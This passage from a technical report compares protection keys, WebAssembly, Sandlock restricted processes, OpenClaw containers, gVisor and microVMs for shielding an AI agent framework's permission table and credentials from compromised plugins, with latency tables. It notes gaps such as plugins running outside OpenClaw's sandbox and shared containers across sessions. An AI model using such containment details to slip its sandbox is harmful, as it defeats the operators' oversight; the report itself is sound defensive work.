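
Labels also change more often than permissions. Every tool result needs a label, and GAAP's disclosure log can grow without limit. The extra pages wouldn't slow the call gate, but the amount of trusted code would be a problem.

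GAAP's prototype is written in Python, so a key couldn't separate its objects from those of a Python plugin in the same interpreter. The prototype stores its permissions and disclosure log in SQLite databases. SQLite could run behind the gate, but it would then become trusted code. A database file on disk would also need protection from any plugin with the process's file rights, just as the policy file does.

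## Protection keys compared with separate processes, containers and virtual machines

A separate process can shield GAAP's labels and the permission table from a Python plugin, but a protection key can't if the plugin runs in the same interpreter. If the framework runs the PDF converter in another process, it needs neither a call gate nor a scan of the library's machine code. The case for protection keys therefore depends on how much overhead moving the converter to another process would add.

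### Five kinds of boundary

Most of the timings in the table below come from two papers. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for short-lived cloud programs, compares a small web server running as an ordinary process and in several kinds of virtual machine on one Intel server. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares ordinary processes, restricted processes and Docker containers on a small workstation. The timings for protection keys are calculated from the cycle counts in ERIM's tests, and the start time for an isolate comes from Varda and colleagues. A round trip is a request and its reply between two sides that are already running.

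| Boundary | What separates the plugin from the permission table | What they still share | Round trip | Start | Plugins it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection keys | The rule in the key register | Address space, file and network rights, kernel | 0.03–0.2 µs | None per call | Buggy, and compromised if the framework also inspects code and controls system calls and signals |
| Software bounds checks, including WebAssembly | Checks that a compiler adds to the plugin's code | Process, language runtime, kernel | No kernel call needed | A few ms for an isolate | All three kinds, unless the compiler or runtime has a bug |
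| Restricted process | Separate address spaces, and kernel rules on files, network and system calls | Kernel | 20–121 µs | 3–6 ms | All three kinds, unless the plugin can exploit a kernel bug |
| Container | Separate address spaces, and separate views of files and network | Kernel | 19 µs | About 300 ms | All three kinds, unless the plugin can exploit a kernel bug |
| Small virtual machine | Separate kernels | Hypervisor and hardware | 240 µs | 70–1,060 ms | All three kinds, unless the plugin can exploit a hypervisor bug |

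The round-trip times were measured on different machines with different kinds of message, so only the large differences are meaningful. For example, a container isn't really faster than a restricted process.

The last column covers only the permission table in memory. The comparison lists a restricted process because a plugin in an ordinary one has the user's own rights and, on some systems, could inspect the agent's memory through the kernel's debugging interface.

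### Software bounds checks and WebAssembly

With bounds checks, the plugin stays in the framework's process. A compiler, or a tool that rewrites compiled programs, adds instructions to the plugin's code that keep each memory access inside the plugin's own region.

WebAssembly builds this confinement into its format. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has one block of memory, and its instructions refer to locations by their distance from the start of the block. *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023) explains that these distances are 32-bit numbers, so a module can address at most 4 GiB. The host program reserves a range of addresses for the module, and any access within that range but outside the module's memory causes a page fault.

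If the PDF converter's author compiled its C code to WebAssembly, an overrun image buffer couldn't reach the send-mail row, but it could still damage the converter's own data. *WADE* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against WebAssembly programs, notes that modules written in C or C++ keep their memory errors, and that all data in a module's memory is permanently writable. A crafted PDF might therefore change the text the converter returns. *Cage* (2024) uses memory tagging on Arm processors to catch such errors inside a module.

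The framework must trust the compiler that adds the checks. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues consider this a weaker basis than ERIM's. They also note that simple bounds checks need a separate defence to stop code from jumping past them. WebAssembly includes restrictions on jumps.

Unlike protection keys, bounds checks slow the plugin's own code. When Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues compiled the SQLite database library to WebAssembly and ran it in Node.js, the most demanding tests took 81 to 193 percent longer. At that rate, a PDF conversion that normally takes 200 milliseconds would take 362 to 586 milliseconds. These tests used a compiler from WebAssembly's early years, and *WADE* describes the format's performance as near-native, so a framework developer would need to measure the slowdown with the actual library.

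### Sandlock's restricted processes

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers' own computers, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and users often can't grant administrator rights. It runs each command as an ordinary Linux process with most of its rights removed. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the coding agent Claude Code similarly uses operating-system features to restrict which files and network connections its shell commands can reach.

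If the mail assistant ran the PDF converter under Sandlock, a conversion would start as follows:

1. The framework creates a child process, which begins with a copy of the framework's memory.
2. The child restricts itself with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files and network ports without administrator rights. The rules might leave it able to read only the converter's program files and one attachment.
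3. The child installs a system call filter. The filter blocks some calls, sends others to a supervisor in the parent process, and lets the rest through to the kernel.
4. Once the supervisor is ready, the child loads the converter. This replaces the copied memory, so the converter receives neither the permission table nor the mail password.

The supervisor makes decisions that depend on information available only while the program runs, such as which server a tool tries to contact. It copies the server's address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, so another thread in the tool can't change the destination after the check. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the operation.

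Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a line of text. It took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without it, and 44 times as long under Docker as under Sandlock. The Redis data store ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, within the normal variation between runs, but reached only about 76 percent of that speed in Docker. Sandlock's main runtime overhead comes from having the supervisor handle each network message, which raised the median round trip for a short message from 20 to 55 microseconds. Rules that restrict only port numbers avoid this delay because the kernel enforces them directly.

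Sandlock can also confine individual tool calls. An MCP server keeps running and starts each call as a new child process with rules for that tool. One server could then offer both the PDF converter and a web search tool, with network access only for the search. Wang and Zheng suggest this arrangement but don't measure it separately. Each call would presumably take the extra 5 milliseconds, plus the time to load the tool's libraries.

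For tools that load slowly, Sandlock can prepare a process once and then make a restricted copy for each task, at about 1,900 copies a second. Each copy starts with whatever was in the original's memory, so the original should never have held the mail password.

Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent are trustworthy. Their threat model excludes kernel bugs, leaks through side effects such as timing, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They recommend small virtual machines for isolating hostile customers who share a machine. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later, and does not start on older versions instead of applying weaker rules. Its security tests consisted of ten allowed or forbidden operations, all of which had the expected result. These results confirm that the basic rules work, but they are little evidence of how Sandlock would withstand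 a determined attacker.

### OpenClaw's container sandbox

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of files, the network and other processes. OpenClaw can run its tools in one. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes an arrangement in which the Gateway keeps the policy, approvals and credentials, and sends tool requests to the container. The default container has no network access, can't change its own system files, and runs under an account without administrator rights. A shell command that the model requests therefore can't access the Gateway's memory.

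However, OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. Commands then run on the Gateway's own machine without asking the user, a default intended for a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The operator can turn the sandbox on for every session or for all but the main one. If a configuration explicitly requires the sandbox and none is available, the call fails.

Even when the sandbox is on, it doesn't protect the permission table from plugins. It covers the tools that run commands and read or edit files, but plugins run in the Gateway process, which stays outside the sandbox according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. To prevent its PDF converter from accessing the table, a plugin would have to run the converter as a command in the container.

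By default, OpenClaw runs all of an agent's sandboxed sessions in the same container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) instead recommends a temporary sandbox for each session, because a sandbox that persists across users can let one session contaminate another. OpenClaw offers this as an optional setting.

Optional sandboxes protect only the people who turn them on. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey in which fewer than 40 percent of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a startup group and a university, so the figure is only a rough guide.

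### Small virtual machines

Containers share a kernel, so a kernel bug that one container can exploit endangers them all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs the plugin on its own reduced kernel. A plugin that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the framework.

gVisor is an intermediate option. It handles a container's system calls in a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, so the container has less direct contact with the real one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents that run under gVisor. It added 2 to 5 milliseconds when an agent opened a network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40 percent. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so neither delay mattered much.

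Published start times for Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, range from under 100 milliseconds to more than a second, partly because researchers measure different things. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds. *Nanvix* reports the time from the request for a new machine to the web server's first reply, which was 1,055 milliseconds from a fresh start and 69 from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine. By the same measure, gVisor took 161 milliseconds and an ordinary process took 3.3.

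Preparing the software can take much longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages. When its files weren't yet on the machine, it took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Restoring a container from a snapshot took 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of saved memory, or about 0.63 seconds for 100 MB. A framework can avoid these delays by keeping the sandbox running between calls, but then one malicious PDF could affect how the converter handles the next one.

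### Ten policy checks a second

If the mail assistant makes ten policy checks a second, a high rate for an agent, protection keys require 20 register writes a second. At 260 cycles each, those writes together take 2 microseconds on a 2.6 GHz processor.

A slower alternative keeps the policy check in the same process but has the kernel switch between separate page tables. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues cite about 1 microsecond per switch for one such system, light-weight contexts. Twenty switches would take about 20 microseconds.

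A policy check takes even longer when it runs in another process. In *Nanvix*'s tests, a round trip to a web server in an ordinary process took 121 microseconds, so ten checks would take about 1.2 milliseconds. The last column of this table shows how many checks the agent could make each second while spending 1 percent of its time waiting for answers.

| Where the policy check runs | One check | Ten checks | Checks a second for a 1% delay |
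|---|---|---|---|
| Same process, behind a protection key | 0.2 µs | 2 µs | 50,000 |
| Same process, in a light-weight context | 2 µs | 20 µs | 5,000 |
| Separate process, short message | 20 µs | 200 µs | 500 |
| Separate process, web request | 121 µs | 1,210 µs | 83 |
| Firecracker virtual machine, web request | 240 µs | 2,400 µs | 42 |
| gVisor, web request | 387 µs | 3,870 µs | 26 |

Even a fast model call of 500 milliseconds takes more than 400 times as long as ten checks in a separate process. Speed alone therefore doesn't justify protection keys at the boundary between an agent and its tools.

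Isolation can slow an agent in ways other than process round trips. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that IsolateGPT, a system that separates an agent's third-party components, adds under 30 percent overhead on most queries. Round trips alone would be unlikely to add close to 30 percent, so larger overheads probably come from other parts of the design.

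### Where protection keys have the advantage

Protection keys are much more useful when a program crosses the boundary hundreds of thousands of times a second. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues compared ERIM with three other methods on the NGINX web server and with a fourth on SQLite.

| Method | Program | Slowdown with this method | Slowdown with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds checks with Intel's MPX instructions | NGINX | 15–30% | Up to 3.5% |
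| Page tables switched through virtualisation hardware | NGINX | 7–15% | 2.1–5.3% |
| Light-weight contexts | NGINX | 20–65% | Up to 5% |
| WebAssembly | SQLite in Node.js | 81–193% | 2–15% |

The middle two comparisons simulate the delay of a register write, because the operating systems those methods required didn't support protection keys. In a separate check, the simulated slowdown came within 2 percent of the real one. Intel has since discontinued MPX, so the MPX row is mainly of historical interest.

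An agent framework might reach such rates if it checked something smaller than a tool call. For example, a system like GAAP could look up a label for every value that a model-written program reads. At thousands of lookups a second, sending each one to another process would cause a noticeable delay, although the framework could send them in batches instead.

Keys also help when a plugin needs a lot of the framework's data. With the integrity-only setting, a search plugin could read an index of several gigabytes in place without being able to change it. Separate processes can also share selected pages, but developers must then arrange the data to work in both address spaces, which is harder for many linked objects than for one large block. The PDF converter needs only a single file, so it would gain little from keys in this respect.

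Memory use matters most to companies that run thousands of customers' programs on each machine. According to Varda and colleagues, an isolate uses a few megabytes, while a typical container uses hundreds. It therefore makes sense for Cloudflare to strengthen its isolates with protection keys instead of giving every customer a container. An assistant with ten plugins doesn't have this problem, because ten containers would need only a few gigabytes.

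Finally, some existing plugins can't move out of the framework's process without a rewrite. They may use the framework's live objects or change how it handles messages, as plugins in OpenClaw's Gateway can. This seems to be the most relevant case for agents, but most such plugins are JavaScript on the framework's own heap, so keys help mainly with the native libraries they call, behind a boundary like BinWrap's.

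### Keys inside a confined process

A framework can combine the two approaches by restricting its whole process's access to files and the network, and using a protection key inside the process to protect the permission table. Sandlock supports the process-wide restrictions, since a running agent can apply the Landlock rules to itself after startup. But the process must keep every right that the mail tools need, so a compromised PDF library could still contact the mail server.

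This combination is complicated if the inner boundary has to stop an attacker, because the framework then needs a monitor such as Garmr, which has more code than Sandlock's roughly 7,000 lines. The two layers could also interfere with each other, because ERIM's version for unmodified Linux kernels and Sandlock's optional run-time policies both rely on the kernel's debugging interface, which only one program at a time can use on a given thread. Nobody appears to have published a test of Sandlock together with a protection-key monitor.

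The second layer is much simpler once the untrusted plugins run in separate restricted processes. The key then only has to guard against accidents in the framework's own native libraries, such as its text parser. If the permission table is in native memory, a call gate can provide this protection without a monitor.
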